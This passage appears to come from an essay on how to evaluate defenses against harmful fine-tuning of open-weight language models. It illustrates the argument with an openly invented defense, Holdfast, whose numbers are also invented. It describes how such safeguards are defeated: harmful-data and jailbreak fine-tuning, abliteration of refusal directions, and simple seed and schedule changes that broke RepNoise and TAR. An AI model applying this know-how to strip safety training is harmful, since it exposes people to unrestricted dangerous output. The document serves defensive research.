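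Defenses, like attacks, should be tuned with equal effort. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes a defense against abliteration (editing a model's refusal direction out of its weights), ran the same search program for 100 trials on each of five defenses and reported the search ranges, but its main comparison uses default settings. Tuning can matter even when a defense fails. Hossain and colleagues found that after tuning, two defenses did less damage to the model's general ability in five of six cases, though neither withstood a strong attack.

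Developers can group attacks by what the attacker changes. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* has separate tables for attacks that vary the training settings, the loss and the order of the data. In the last group, the attacker trains for 400 steps on harmful examples either before or after 1,600 steps on math problems. Carlini and colleagues also prefer a short table of different, carefully tuned attacks to a huge table of similar ones.

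Releasing the tested model saves outsiders a lot of work. When Athalye and colleagues re-tested image defenses in 2018, they spent five times as long re-implementing them as evaluating them. The released model also has to be the one that produced the published numbers, because otherwise a failed re-test is little evidence against those numbers.

### The standard applied to an imaginary defense

Suppose that developers have trained a defense called Holdfast into one chat model with 8 billion parameters. All the numbers that follow are invented.

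| Item | Entry for Holdfast |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker has the weights, knows the method and fine-tunes for up to 1,000 steps of 16 examples. Editing weights directly is out of scope. |
| Successful attack | Harmfulness above 0.5, with at most 10% of MMLU-Pro accuracy lost |
| Equal effort | 40 trials per attack type on each model, after tuning both on separate data |
| Ranges searched | Learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³; warm-up from 0 to 100 steps; constant or cosine schedule; three prompt templates |
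| Seeds | Five new runs at each model's worst setting for each attack type |
| Data | New test questions for those runs; one attack dataset from a source that Holdfast's training never used |
| Judges | A rubric judge and a trained classifier; people labeled 400 answers |
| Losses before any attack | MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 43% to 41%; refusals of harmless requests rose from 4% to 9% |
| Release | The defended model, the training code and the attack code |

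The next table gives the harmfulness scores from the rubric judge, by attack type.

| Attack type | Undefended, median | Undefended, worst | Defended, median | Defended, worst | Gain, worst runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, LoRA | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Harmful data, all weights | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| Harmful data, new source | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
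| Jailbreak-tuning | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Harmless instructions | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

The worst-case gain is 0.87 − 0.85 = 0.02, or 0.05 with the second judge. The last column averages 0.09, which reflects neither the failure against jailbreak-tuning nor the fairly good result on harmless data. A paper that showed only the median LoRA run could have reported a 37% reduction in harmfulness.

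During the most damaging attack, the two models changed as follows.

| Steps | 0 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, harmfulness | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Defended, harmfulness | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Undefended, MMLU-Pro | 43% | 43% | 42% | 41% | 41% |
| Defended, MMLU-Pro | 41% | 41% | 40% | 39% | 38% |

Holdfast delays the attack, and the model stays useful to the attacker throughout. An attacker limited to 200 steps would use a shorter schedule, so the developers separately searched for attacks of at most 200 steps, again with 40 trials for each of the four harmful types. The highest score was 0.47 for the defended model and 0.86 for the undefended one. They repeated the worst setting five times, and the defended model stayed below 0.5 each time. Five failed attacks do not rule out a success rate of up to 45%.

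Human labelers checked 100 random answers from each model after its worst jailbreak-tuning run, and another 100 from each after harmless fine-tuning. After jailbreak-tuning, they found 88 harmful answers from the undefended model and 85 from the defended one. The difference of 3 points has a margin of error of about 9, so the labels don't show a gain. After harmless fine-tuning, they found 36 harmful answers from the undefended model and 13 from the defended one. This difference of 23 points has a margin of about 11, so the gain is probably real.

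These results would support an abstract along the following lines:

> On one 8-billion-parameter model, Holdfast lowered harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.38 to 0.14 in the worst of five runs. In our search, no harmful fine-tuning of up to 200 steps raised harmfulness above 0.5. Harmful fine-tuning for 1,000 steps made the model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

The claim doesn't use the words "durable" or "tamper-resistant", and it covers one released model because the developers trained only one. They should also mention that the delay costs the attacker about $8, since going from 200 to 1,000 steps adds 800 steps at the earlier estimate of about one cent each.

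### What small laboratories can afford

At the same price per step, the searches and repeats for Holdfast would cost at most about $5,100 in training, plus the cost of scoring and labeling. This is a lot for a university group to spend on one table, and Beyer and colleagues concede that larger tests raise the barrier to entry. They also note that 50 requests were enough for one convincing demonstration of strong attacks because the effect was so large.

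A group with less money can make a narrower claim, for example by testing LoRA alone, with 20 trials per model, and saying that full fine-tuning is untested. The result is still useful if the paper states this limit in the abstract as well as in an appendix. The group also doesn't need to pay for a large model at first. In preliminary searches by Hossain and colleagues, LoRA attacks brought undefended models with 32 and 70 billion parameters to 0.86 and 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for smaller models from the same families. Testing on small models therefore doesn't seem to exaggerate the danger, although these searches included no defenses.

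Skipping the work may not save effort overall. Beyer and colleagues observe that when each paper uses its own subset of questions, later researchers have to rerun every earlier method to compare it with theirs. Shared software such as TamperBench makes this rerunning easier and can also apply the same search to a new defense.

A related objection is that machine learning has advanced despite poor metrics. Beyer and colleagues note that image generators improved rapidly while researchers criticized the standard scores. But nobody was searching for the inputs on which those scores were most misleading. Researchers working on adversarial examples were always searching for such inputs, and Beyer and colleagues themselves blame faulty evaluations for part of that field's slow progress.

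### Attacks that nobody tried

No search covers every attack, and even a long list of failed attacks proves nothing about attacks outside the list. A paper should still state the range of attacks its claim covers, so that others can test the claim. Without a stated range, the defense's developers and its critics can argue indefinitely about whether an attack was fair.

Developers may also start to build defenses that pass the standard tests but few others. Beyer and colleagues describe R2D2, a prompt defense trained against one attack. It also did fairly well against other attacks that aim for the same opening words in the answer, but remained vulnerable to one that depends little on those words. Benchmarks themselves can be too lenient. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, Carlini (2019) objected that the platform, which compares image defenses, tested each one with attacks crafted against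 undefended models.

TamperBench avoids that mistake by searching again for each model. Other researchers can add new attacks to it, but a developer can still design a defense around the ones already on its public list. Beyer and colleagues suggest releasing new test sets regularly, for example every quarter. That would help with memorized questions but not with a defense built around known training methods. To test such a defense, somebody has to study how it works and design an attack on it, as Qi and colleagues did when they traced TAR's resistance to unstable early steps. I would give an attack of this kind priority over a larger search if a group could do only one.

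### Publishing attacks that work

A paper that meets the standard also describes the most damaging attack the defense's developers found, which someone could copy. This risk is smaller when the attack is ordinary. The changes that broke RepNoise and TAR were new seeds, standard software and a common schedule, which an attacker would probably have tried anyway. The risk is greater for unusual methods and for models with dangerous knowledge.

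Zloczower and colleagues used public data, reported only aggregate scores and released their training and evaluation code, but withheld both the attacked and the defended models. Withholding attacked models hinders readers little, since they can repeat the attack with the code. Withholding a defended model is harder to justify when a paper proposes the defense, because outsiders can't test the model behind the claim. For the riskiest cases, developers could publish the ranges of settings and the scores, and share the exact settings only with reviewers and other evaluators. But the defense's own method shouldn't be secret. Carlini and colleagues follow the old rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works.

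### Defenses against accidents only

Most customers who fine-tune a model aren't attacking it, and a strict security test could lead reviewers to reject a defense that would help these customers. For example, Hossain and colleagues found that the released CRL model had an average harmfulness of 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.35 for the undefended Llama 3. After malicious fine-tuning, both averaged 0.85. A single average over both kinds of fine-tuning would have suggested that CRL helped slightly with both, when it helped only with the harmless kind.

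A paper that claims only this kind of protection can leave out the search for harmful attacks. It should test the settings that customers commonly use, on several harmless datasets, and report how often a run ends above the harmfulness threshold. The undefended model needs well-chosen settings here, as in the comparison by Kim and colleagues. Customers must also be able to teach the defended model their task, so the paper should report how well it learned.

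### Who requires such reports

Conferences have begun to press for this kind of reporting, but only in general terms. NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences, have started to include reproducibility and quality standards in their guidelines, according to Beyer and colleagues (ICML 2026), who want such rules to be mandatory and specific to each subfield because researchers tend to ignore general advice that doesn't fit their work. They also ask reviewers to reject papers that fall short.

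Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, had begun to suggest durable safeguards as a way to manage the risks of open-weight models. Guidance can suggest safeguards without specifying what evidence should support them, and it is unclear whether any conference, government body or model developer required the items above by late 2026.
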